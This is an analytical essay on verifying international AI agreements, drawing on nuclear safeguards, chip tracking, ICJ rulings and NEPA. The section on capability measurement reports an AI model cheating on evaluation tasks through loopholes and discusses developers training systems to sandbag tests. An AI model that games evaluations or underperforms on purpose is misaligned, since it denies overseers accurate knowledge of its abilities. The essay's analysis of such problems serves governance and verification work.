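The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Iraq accepted these checks, known as safeguards, in the 1970s. Its government declared its nuclear material, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and inspectors regularly counted and measured it and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the agency the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and within months inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

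In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its existing safeguards agreement. The state must then declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, in addition to what it already declares. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples of dust and soil. After a wider review, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, whereas without the protocol it normally concludes this only about declared material. But the protocol is optional, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

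A check on correctness can also expose an omission. In 1992 the agency analysed samples from North Korea and found that they did not match the country's declaration of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked to see two waste sites, and North Korea refused.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the IAEA's tools one by one for lessons that AI inspectors could use. Dust sampling has no close equivalent for AI. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, whereas a training run gives off heat while it lasts and afterwards leaves files that its owner can move or encrypt.

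### Five duties compared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the checking of large-scale AI computation into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers did what they declared, that the declared activity obeys the rules, that known data centres ran no other large-scale computation, and that no large data centre is hidden. A careful violator will choose whichever kind of cheating inspectors are worst at catching. For example, if inspectors would catch three kinds 90% of the time but would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, their chance of catching that violator is 20%.

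The table applies the same questions to five duties that an AI treaty might contain. The first three are procedural and the last two are substantive.

| Duty | What an outsider can observe | Access needed to check it | What a violator can hide | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify others of large training runs | The notice, new data centres, later products | Chip records and usage data, plus a search for undeclared sites | A run at a secret site, or one split up or labelled as ordinary use | Low: a query and an explanation |
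| Report incidents | Damage or traces outside the company | The developer's logs, messages and staff | Anything that stayed inside the company, and the date when staff learned of it | Moderate: a public accusation of concealment |
| Assess a system before deployment | Whether a study exists, and when the product came out | Test records, and the system itself to repeat the tests | Weak tests, omitted results, earlier use inside the company | Moderate: repeated tests and a delayed release |
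| Stay under a compute cap | Large sites, chip sales, power use | The same as for notification | The same as for notification | High: a halt to a lawful and expensive run, or rivals leaving the treaty |
| Stay under a capability cap | The behaviour of released products | The system without its safeguards, its reasoning records and the means to improve it | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | High: the withdrawal of a permitted product |

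False alarms do more harm under a cap because the accusation is more serious. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand closer access, and only later seek a temporary pause or a partial penalty.

Incident reports are unusually hard to check. If the deadline is 72 hours from discovery, an inspector has to establish when someone at the company first understood what had happened, and the only evidence may be a few internal messages. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* (2026) offers guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents, including whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. An outside analyst would need the developer's own records to do this.

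### Counting chips

Duties tied to computation are easier to check because computation needs physical equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, explains that chips are easier to control than AI's other ingredients, data and algorithms, which people can copy.

A chip registry would start at the factory, where the manufacturer would record each chip's identity and buyer. The buyer would declare where the chip was, and each later sale, move or destruction would add an entry. Inspectors would then pick entries at random and ask to see the chips. If an owner has diverted 10,000 chips out of a million, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has diverted only 100, they need to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Sampling entries would not reveal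 a chip that never entered the registry, so inspectors would also have to compare the entries with factory output and look for secret production.

Manufacturers already keep sales records, and a handful of companies make most advanced chips. But states would have to create the international registry and find the chips that companies sold before it existed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have police and intelligence agencies trace those older chips through mandatory reports, supply records, power use and surprise inspections.

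### Watching from outside

Satellites can photograph a data centre being built, infrared images show the heat it gives off, and electricity records help estimate its size. States can already gather much of this evidence without anybody's permission, but it reveals much less about what the computers are doing. A pattern of power use may help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but not a permitted model from a prohibited one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a state could hide a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory.

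How useful satellites are also depends on the size of the run. The next table assumes that sixteen H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the rate given earlier, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

| Size of run | Where the figure appears | H100s needed to finish in three months | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Reporting threshold in the superintelligence draft | 1 or 2 | 2 kilowatts |
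| 10²⁴ FLOP | Compute cap in the same draft | 120 | 170 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 12,000 | 17 megawatts |

A training run at California's threshold needs an industrial site. A run at the draft's cap would fit in the basement of an office building, and one at the draft's reporting threshold uses about as much power as an electric kettle. Newer chips would need less space and power.

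Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which works out to roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more. To cover smaller projects, the superintelligence draft bans keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips are too few to reach the draft's cap quickly but enough to pass its reporting threshold. Inspectors could therefore enforce the cap fairly well but miss many small runs that states had a duty to report.

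### Going inside

On-site inspectors can count chips, compare a building with its plans, and check seals and cameras for tampering. They already do similar work at nuclear plants. At an AI data centre they would be close to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and at a military data centre they would also be close to state secrets. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed later UN inspections partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what inspectors learned about his security services to attack him. A government that is obeying the rule may still refuse access for a similar reason. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspecting the facilities does not expose the equipment.

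Counting chips also doesn't show what they computed. Inspectors could attach power meters and compare the readings with the developer's declared work. Ten thousand H100s working for three months can perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer declares 6 × 10²⁵ and the meters show the chips were busy almost the whole time, a large amount of work is unexplained. But a 5 percent error in the estimate is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft treaty's cap. The meters therefore suit rules about the largest runs, and Baker and colleagues accept that a small share of computation would go undetected.

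More precise records could come from the chips themselves or from devices that read the traffic between them. Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could use such records to prove what it had trained without handing over the model:

1. During training, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings computed from the code and data that fix their content without revealing it.
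2. The developer later sends the full code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, so the developer cannot substitute a harmless version.
4. The same computers run the agreed tests and release only the result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail".

Parts of this already exist. Leading chips have "confidential computing" features, which let several parties run an agreed program on data that none of them can read. The UK AI Security Institute tried some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But they were built to protect customers from thieves and from cloud providers that might look at their data, and a government that owns the chips and wants to cheat is a much stronger opponent. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count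 of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices attached to existing chips avoid some of that expense. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and install them within months if governments made a concentrated effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because several problems remain unsolved, such as detecting code written to fool the checks. The two groups roughly agree on whether states can verify rules on computation in data centres. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet do so, but could after five years of serious work.

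### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Training an advanced model has involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose showing employees some of their employer's declarations, so that staff can recognise a falsehood, and holding regular meetings between employees and inspectors. If everybody attends, the person who reports a violation doesn't stand out. Inspectors could also offer rewards, and could limit their questions to the treaty's subject to protect other secrets.

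Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation by itself. Three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are features inside chips, devices that read network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. A determined government could make whistleblowing and interviews less effective by giving the prohibited work to a small, closely watched group and treating anyone who spoke to inspectors as a traitor. There will also be fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement rest on personnel alone, but they value interviews as an addition that states could arrange quickly. The layers also support one another, because a state that tampers with its power meters needs people to do it, and those people may disclose it.

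### Why capability is harder to measure

Even with perfect access to a system, evaluators may not be able to determine what it can do. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tries to measure a system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. It tested Sol on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the raw record of the model's reasoning.

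Sol cheated by breaking rules or exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
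| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

A system that exploits a loophole hasn't shown that it can do the task, but counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability, since it might have succeeded honestly if the loophole had not been there. Discarding the attempts threw away data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

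If a treaty had banned systems with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would have been allowed under METR's usual scoring rule and banned under the other two. Negotiators could settle the legal question by choosing a scoring rule in advance, but they still wouldn't know whether the system was dangerous, and developers could train their systems to pass under that rule.

METR also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. A treaty could hardly give the inspected country the same power. OpenAI had no cap to stay below, but a developer with one would benefit from a low score. It could train a system to perform badly on purpose (known as sandbagging) or give inspectors a version without the tools that make it effective.

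Harack and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an uneven burden of proof. A state can show that its system has an ability by demonstrating it, but a failed test doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because a better prompt or further training might bring it out. A capability cap requires proof of absence for every system it covers. A compute cap also requires proof of absence, since inspectors must rule out hidden runs, but the world has a finite number of chips, and the more of them inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden run can be. Inspectors can't narrow down a system's untested abilities in this way, because they don't know how many there are.

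### Are procedural duties easier to verify?

Supporters of starting with procedural duties sometimes claim that these are easier to check, which is true only of filing. Anyone who receives the documents can see whether a government submitted an assessment by the deadline, even if the assessment is worthless. To judge its quality, inspectors would have to repeat the tests, and they would then face the same measurement problems as under a capability cap.

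For training runs, a duty to notify is no easier to verify than a cap set at the same size, because inspectors have to rule out secret runs above that size in both cases. The size matters more than the kind of duty. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would be far easier to verify than a duty to notify runs above 10²². A duty to report incidents may be harder to verify than either, because an incident that stays inside a company leaves no physical trace comparable to a data centre.

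Procedural duties have the advantage that states can accept weaker verification of them. A state has less reason to hide a training run that it only has to report, because the run is lawful, although commercial or military secrecy may still lead it to do so. If one state conceals a run, the others lose information, but they have not held back their own programmes because they believed everyone else was doing the same. Harack and colleagues recall that governments accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The same governments agreed on a chemical weapons treaty only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. If governments come to see advanced AI as decisive for their security, they will probably demand the stricter standard applied to chemical weapons before they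 accept a cap.

The same advantage makes states less willing to open their laboratories to inspection for a reporting duty. Few governments would let foreign inspectors near their most valuable models just to confirm that a report was accurate.

### Do they prepare the ground for verifying limits?

The other common claim is that reporting now will make limits verifiable later. Declarations do give inspectors a starting point. They can test a statement about a specific site much more easily than they can search a whole country, and they can compare declarations from different years, or from a chip's seller and its buyer. Baker and colleagues add that a duty to cooperate with inspectors can provide useful evidence. If a state refuses access, the others may not be able to prove that it broke a limit, but the refusal can count as a procedural violation.

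The nuclear and biological cases are less encouraging. Iraq filed declarations for years, and inspectors following the routine based on them went to the wrong buildings. States have filed returns under the Biological Weapons Convention for decades, some of them false, and this has not led to an inspection system. Harack and colleagues note that confidence-building measures of this kind are "not themselves intended to be verified". A government that expects a cap to follow also has a reason to declare too few chips from the start so that it can keep the rest secret.

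Whether reporting duties would help inspectors check a later cap depends on what states have to report. Incident reports and safety assessments tell other governments about dangers, but inspectors could not use them to find a secret data centre. Declarations of chips and sites would be directly useful for checking a cap, especially if the treaty also gave inspectors a right to look for omissions. A cap would also need meters, network devices and a neutral data centre. Reporting alone would not produce these, so governments would have to pay for them while the treaty still contained no limits.

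Delay undermines a chip registry more than any other duty, because inspectors must later find every chip sold before the registry opens. One estimate cited by Baker and colleagues put Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024 at between 1.5 and 2 million, up from half a million the year before.

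## What follows when a state skips the procedure?

If other states can show that a government never sent a required notice, they can claim that it broke international law. A state in breach owes reparation, which may mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", usually an acknowledgement of the wrong. In 2010 and 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled on states that had consulted or assessed only after building. In both cases the only remedy for the skipped procedure was the Court's declaration that the state had broken the law.

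### A pulp mill that stayed

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a state planning works that could affect the river must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to judge whether the other state might suffer significant damage. If so, the planning state must send the other its plans. The other state has 180 days to reply and, if it objects, the two have another 180 days to agree. The procedure can hold up a project for 390 days.

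Uruguay authorised two pulp mills near the town of Fray Bentos without first informing the commission. Argentina sued in May 2006 and asked the Court to suspend construction during the case, but the judges declined that July. Maljean-Dubois and Richard report in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* that the Spanish company behind one mill abandoned it in September. The other mill, Orion, opened in November 2007 and had been running for more than two years when the Court gave judgment.

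In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate. The companies had given the commission some information, but this did not fulfil Uruguay's duty to inform, because the treaty placed that duty on the state. The court found by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not broken its substantive duties, because the evidence did not show that the mill had harmed the river or that Uruguay had supervised it carelessly.

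Argentina had argued that Uruguay should dismantle the mill because procedural and substantive duties were inseparable. The Court accepted that the procedure helped to prevent harm, but held that a state answers for each kind of duty separately. It refused to order dismantling because Uruguay had been free to build without Argentina's consent once the negotiating period ended. It also refused compensation for losses in tourism and farming. It saw no need to demand guarantees about future conduct, since courts presume that states act in good faith.

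This gives states only a weak legal incentive to follow the procedure. The treaty did bar Uruguay from letting construction begin while the talks continued, and Uruguay broke that rule. But the waiting period was long over by the time the Court ruled, and no remedy could give Argentina back its chance to argue for changes to the plans.

Uruguay also faced pressure outside court. From November 2006, Argentine protesters blockaded a bridge between the two countries, and the International Court of Justice rejected Uruguay's request for an order against the blockade. The protesters objected to the mills themselves, so they might have blocked the bridge even if Uruguay had sent every notice on time. Later in 2010, the two governments agreed to monitor the mill and the river together.

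### A road without an assessment

The 2015 judgment concerned another border river, the San Juan between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Each state accused the other of failing to assess its works properly. Nicaragua had dredged the river, and Costa Rica had built a road along the bank. In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* (2015), the judges set out three steps under general international law, which binds states even without a treaty:

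1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether it carries a risk of significant harm across the border.
2. If it does, the state must carry out an impact assessment before work begins. The state's own law or authorisation process settles what the assessment has to cover.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

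Nicaragua's own 2006 study found that its dredging would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado River in Costa Rica, and experts for both sides confirmed this. The Court therefore held that Nicaragua did not have to carry out a cross-border assessment or give notice.

The road did carry a significant risk. It was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 kilometres, often within 100 metres of the water. Costa Rica said that it had made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one. It also pleaded an emergency, because Nicaraguan troops had occupied land that both countries claimed. The Court rejected this defence, partly because the road would take years to finish and the government had declared the emergency only after work began. Costa Rica's later studies did not satisfy the obligation either, because they assessed the effects of stretches already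 built, not future risks.

Nicaragua still could not prove significant harm. Experts estimated that the road contributed at most 2 percent of the river's sediment, and nobody knew how much the river had carried before the road was built. Costa Rica may have benefited from skipping the assessment, which would normally have recorded the river's condition in advance. Costa Rica replied that Nicaragua, which owns the river, could have taken samples upstream and downstream of the works.

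The Court declared that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess, but did not order it to restore the land or pay compensation. It also declined to examine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because it had already found that there was no assessment. Brunnée considers this reasoning unclear, but thinks the judges probably meant that the duty to notify arises only after an assessment has found a risk. If so, a state that skips the assessment may also avoid a ruling on its failure to notify.

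In the same judgment, the Court treated Nicaragua's trespass more severely. Nicaragua had dug channels on Costa Rican territory, and the Court ordered it to compensate Costa Rica for the material damage. In 2018 the Court set the compensation at about $379,000.

### Can a state breach its duty of care without causing harm?

Although these remedies are modest, Brunnée sees practical value in procedural claims. A claimant can show fairly easily that a state made no assessment, while proving harm may take years of scientific dispute, as it did on the San Juan. A successful claim can sometimes prompt the other state to correct harmful conduct or take better precautions. She adds in *International Environmental Law and Community Interests* (Brunnée 2016) that procedural duties can help where substantive rules are vague or states are reluctant to invoke them.

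Her legal argument starts from the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, which requires reasonable care. A state that never examined the risks may not have taken such care, so skipping the assessment can breach the duty to prevent harm as well as the duty to assess. But in both judgments the Court found a procedural breach and, without proof of harm, no substantive breach. It left unclear whether carelessness alone breaches the duty to prevent harm.

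Two judges in the 2015 cases wanted the Court to be clearer, but disagreed about where the duty to assess comes from. Judge Donoghue questioned whether customary law contained a separate duty to assess. She treated assessment as part of taking care, and thought that careless planning could itself breach the duty to prevent harm.

John Dugard, whom Costa Rica had appointed to the bench for the case, insisted that the duty to carry out an assessment was separate from the duty of care. If it came only from the duty of care, he warned, a state could skip the assessment, wait to see whether anything went wrong, and then argue that it had never needed to take care. He thought the Court's own reasoning was retrospective in this way. A separate duty would depend on the risk at the time the state planned the project, which is a lower threshold than proof of significant harm.

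The Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change settled much of this question. According to Brunnée's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the Court held that states meet their duty of care through both substantive and procedural steps. The procedural ones include assessing risks and notifying and consulting states that might be harmed. A state that fails to take appropriate action may break the law "whether that act causes harm or not". Brunnée concludes that failing to assess a climate risk could therefore breach the duty to prevent harm.

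The opinion also expands what a claimant can ask for. A state in breach must stop its wrongful conduct and not repeat it, even if nobody can prove harm, though compensation still requires that proof. States owe the duties to protect the climate to all states, so a state can bring a claim without being injured itself. Brunnée reads this as covering all duties to prevent environmental harm, including the procedural ones. The Court also held that a state breaches its duty of care if it disregards plausible signs of serious or irreversible harm because the science is uncertain.

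But an advisory opinion does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case. It is still uncertain whether the Court would halt an otherwise lawful project until the state completes a missing assessment, as some domestic courts do.

### Committees instead of courts

States can also set up a committee to examine breaches, which is usually cheaper and less hostile than a lawsuit. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its parties, most of them European, to assess projects that may cause significant harm across borders and to notify the countries at risk. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Each has a compliance committee that reports to a meeting of the parties, and members of the public can complain directly to the Aarhus committee. Neither committee can fine a state or stop a project.

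In 2016 the Espoo committee found that Britain should have notified other countries before it approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England. The British government had considered harm abroad unlikely, but it could not rule out a severe accident that would affect other countries. After the finding, Britain asked the convention's other parties whether they wanted to be notified and let those that did comment, but construction continued.

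Belarus responded differently when Lithuania complained in 2011 about a nuclear plant Belarus was building about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. The Espoo committee found breaches, and in 2019 the parties concluded that Belarus had still not properly explained its choice of site. The plant started supplying electricity in November 2020. In 2021 the Aarhus parties went further and voted to suspend Belarus's special rights under that convention, after the government dissolved an environmental group that had campaigned against the plant. Belarus left the convention the following year.

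Neither power station moved or closed. The committees had more influence on a government that wanted to stay in good standing with the other parties, but even then the remedy was late consultation.

### What carries over to AI

Some legal scholars argue that states already have duties of this kind for AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law, through the precautionary principle, obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), Coco and Dias make the related argument that a patchwork of existing duties requires states to protect others from harm through computer networks. No international court has yet applied these duties to the development of AI.

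Even in environmental law, the basis of the duty to notify is disputed. Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Legitimacy of International Environmental Law*, argues that the duty rests mainly on treaties and that states have not firmly agreed on its place in general international law. The San Juan cases weaken her doubt, because Nicaragua and Costa Rica both accepted a general duty to notify and the Court endorsed one. But she also points out that the duty's exact content varies from treaty to treaty.

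These duties don't automatically extend to AI. Fitzmaurice notes that the UN International Law Commission's draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that may cause it through their "physical consequences". The articles might cover an AI agent that shut down a foreign hospital's equipment, but probably not one that copied health records. Governments also disagree about how far the duty of care applies to computer networks. Israel, for example, has doubted that the duty is a binding rule in that context.

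The involvement of private companies is less of an obstacle. Because the duty of care extends to how a state regulates private operators, a government that required no assessments from its AI developers could be at fault even if it ran no laboratory. The pulp mill ruling also suggests that a company's report would not fulfill its government's treaty duty. If the United States had owed Australia notice of the OpenAI agent's entry into the Medicare portal, OpenAI's message might have helped Australian officials, but the US government would still have breached its duty.

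Delay is a greater problem. The Court took ten weeks to decide on Argentina's request to suspend building and almost four years to reach judgment. Many training runs would be nearly finished after ten weeks, and a system could be copied or released long before a final ruling. Proving harm would also be difficult if the only records of the system's condition before an incident belonged to the company that built it. If the harm were sudden and catastrophic, a declaration or even compensation would help little.

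Many states also cannot be sued without their consent to the particular case. Just over seventy of the UN's 193 members have accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, often with exceptions. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s. Argentina could sue because the river treaty allowed either side to bring a dispute to the Court. Washington and Beijing have published no comparable clause for their AI incident channel.

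Supporters of early limits can point out that a cap would allow a court to order a stronger remedy than a duty to notify would. A training run above the cap would be unlawful for as long as it lasted, so a court could order the state to stop it, whereas a run that the state merely failed to report might become lawful once the state gave notice. But this advantage also depends on a court with jurisdiction. Without one, the other parties would have to respond to either breach themselves, for example by withholding their own reports or suspending technical cooperation.

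## Does a duty to assess and disclose change what gets done?

The International Court of Justice left the pulp mill running and the border road in place, although the states responsible had skipped required steps. American federal courts have often been stricter in enforcing the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970. The Act requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of their plans, then leaves them free to proceed. Courts can halt a project until the agency has done this properly. Few procedural duties have been in force for as long or scrutinized as closely, so NEPA's record is unusually good evidence on whether a duty to assess consequences changes decisions.

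### How the duty works

NEPA binds federal agencies, but it affects private companies whenever they need federal money, land or a permit. It applies to an Army dam, a state highway built with a federal grant and a company's gas wells on federal land. It does not apply to a factory on private land if the factory needs no federal money or permit.

An agency traditionally works through five steps:

1. It checks whether the action belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect, such as routine maintenance. If so, it can usually go ahead without further study.
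2. If it is unsure how serious the effects will be, it writes a short environmental assessment. When the assessment finds no significant effect, the agency publishes that finding and the review ends.
3. For a major action that will significantly affect the environment, it must write a full environmental impact statement. It asks the public what the study should cover, then publishes a draft that compares the proposal with alternatives, including carrying on as before.
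4. It takes comments on the draft, answers them in a final statement, and records its decision. It may combine parts of several alternatives.
5. People whom the decision would harm can ask a federal court to review it.

Most decisions never get past the first step. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, cited official estimates that about 95 percent of reviews were exemptions and fewer than 1 percent were full statements.

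NEPA does not give anyone a right to sue, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. A judge who finds a review inadequate can cancel the approval, stop construction or send the review back to the agency for more work.

### Courts enforced the steps and left the choice alone

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power stations, had its staff write environmental reports under the National Environmental Policy Act, but the boards that heard licence applications could ignore the reports unless somebody objected. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Calvert Cliffs*, a case about a plant on Chesapeake Bay, that this made a mockery of the Act. The court required officials to weigh environmental effects at every important stage, rather than merely keep a report in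 the file. The Commission rewrote its rules, which held up licensing for more than a year.

The *Calvert Cliffs* court also suggested that judges could overturn a decision that clearly gave too little weight to the environment. That would have added a substantive duty to the procedural one, but the Supreme Court rejected the idea in *Strycker's Bay* (1980). The federal housing department had approved a site for low-income housing in Manhattan. It had rejected other sites partly because moving the project would have delayed it by two years. An appeals court thought the department had given delay too much weight. The Supreme Court held that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, a court cannot tell it how to rank them against its other concerns.

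The next important case concerned a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service warned in its environmental impact statement that the resort could pollute the valley's air and harm its large herd of mule deer, and an appeals court ruled that the agency needed a complete plan for repairing the damage. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It held that a statement must discuss ways of reducing harm, but the agency need not adopt any of them, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it led to the loss of the entire herd. Mandelker (1989) recalls that environmental groups had awaited the ruling with some concern because the Court's earlier decisions had not been especially favorable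 to the Act, but his title, *NEPA Alive and Well*, suggests that he thought the Act had survived.

The wording of NEPA did not make this outcome inevitable, because the statute also sets out policies, such as acting as a trustee of the environment for later generations. Legal Planet's *Enforcing NEPA’s Forgotten Mandate* argues that Congress meant agencies to take these policies seriously, and that White House reviewers should enforce them because the courts won't. Treaties also often put broad aims next to exact procedures, and their drafters may likewise find that only the procedures are enforceable.

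In 2025 the Supreme Court loosened its control over the procedure as well. The federal railway regulator had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). An appeals court still found the study too narrow because it had not fully examined the oil drilling at one end of the journey and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises the decision as holding that the regulator did not have to study projects separate in time and place, and that the lower court owed the regulator's judgement substantial deference.

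The Court also accepted that a judge who finds a flaw in an agency's review need not always cancel the approval while the agency fixes it, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains. This may matter more in practice than the ruling about scope, because agencies are careful in large part for fear of losing an approval.

### Shorter reviews and fewer common rules

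Congress's June 2023 amendments had already limited agencies to two years and, in most cases, 150 pages for a full statement, not counting appendices. They also let companies draft the documents under an agency's supervision.

The White House went further by removing the binding, government-wide rules that its Council on Environmental Quality had issued since 1978. These contained much of the working procedure, including the duty to invite public comments on a draft. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew them all from 11 April 2025, and the Council made the withdrawal final, unchanged, in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Council concluded that it had never had the authority to bind other agencies, so each agency's own procedures now govern its reviews. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental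 Justice Tracker* notes that many of those procedures were decades old and did not match the 2023 amendments. Several agencies replaced theirs with shorter ones in the summer of 2025.

In July 2025 Congress let companies pay a fee for a faster review, with a one-year deadline for a full statement. That December the House of Representatives passed a bill that would shorten the time for filing lawsuits and restrict judges' power to cancel approvals.

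### What happened to the projects

NEPA's effect is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe the same project both with and without a review. They also miss projects that officials, expecting an embarrassing study, quietly dropped or never proposed. In 2022, Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues were still proposing a framework for judging how well reviews perform (*Toward NEPA performance*).

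Serge Taylor's 1984 book *Making Bureaucracies Think* examined how the Forest Service, which sold timber, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams, responded to NEPA in its first decade. Both agencies were assessing projects they wanted to carry out, much as AI developers do when they test their own systems. The Act led them to hire biologists and other specialists, who at first had little influence over the foresters and engineers. Lawsuits gave the specialists more influence, because they could warn their superiors that an omission would lose the agency a lawsuit. Environmental groups, in turn, depended on the facts the specialists put into the documents. Taylor found that the agencies dropped or improved some of the worst proposals early, but more often made modest changes that cost little. His book gives a convincing account of how a procedural duty can work, though it doesn't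 measure how much damage the duty prevented.

Officials have occasionally said that a review saved them from a mistake. In 1992 the energy secretary, James Watkins, told Congress "thank God for NEPA". He had been under pressure to choose a type of reactor for making nuclear weapons material, and he thought an early choice would have been wrong. The delay was useful partly by luck, because the end of the Cold War had meanwhile reduced the need for the material.

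In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane and colleagues tested the accuracy of impact statements by comparing 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what happened later. Fewer than a third of the forecasts were clearly close. Few were clearly wrong, largely because many were too vague to be proved wrong. The study did not measure the forecasts' influence, and even a poor forecast can prompt a useful redesign. But a poor forecast can also falsely reassure people, as can an AI assessment based on unreliable tests.

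Because forecasts were this weak, Karkkainen (2002) argued in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that agencies should rely less on prediction and more on monitoring, so that they find and correct their errors during a project's life. He also described how agencies change projects to avoid writing a full statement, because it is so slow and expensive. The full statements don't show this effect. If a road planner moves the route away from a wetland and promises to replant trees, the agency can find that the remaining effects are not significant and stop after the short assessment.

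NEPA's largest effect may be that agencies reduce a project's environmental harm to avoid writing a full statement, since they have written tens of thousands of short assessments a year and only a few hundred full statements. Nobody knows how large this effect is, because the short assessments attract little outside scrutiny and agencies seldom check whether the promised measures worked. A threshold for AI assessments could also change what developers do, for better or worse. To avoid a full assessment, a developer might remove a dangerous ability from its model, or it might just shift computation out of training to stay below the threshold.

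### Before and after in the oil fields

Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, analysed 13 impact statements for oil and gas projects in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming, comparing each company's first proposal with the project that the government approved. Predicted emissions of nitrogen oxides and of coarse and fine dust fell by 23 percent or more. Most of the reduction in impacts came between the draft and final statements, when the public and other agencies comment. Reductions were also larger when the statement covered more alternatives.

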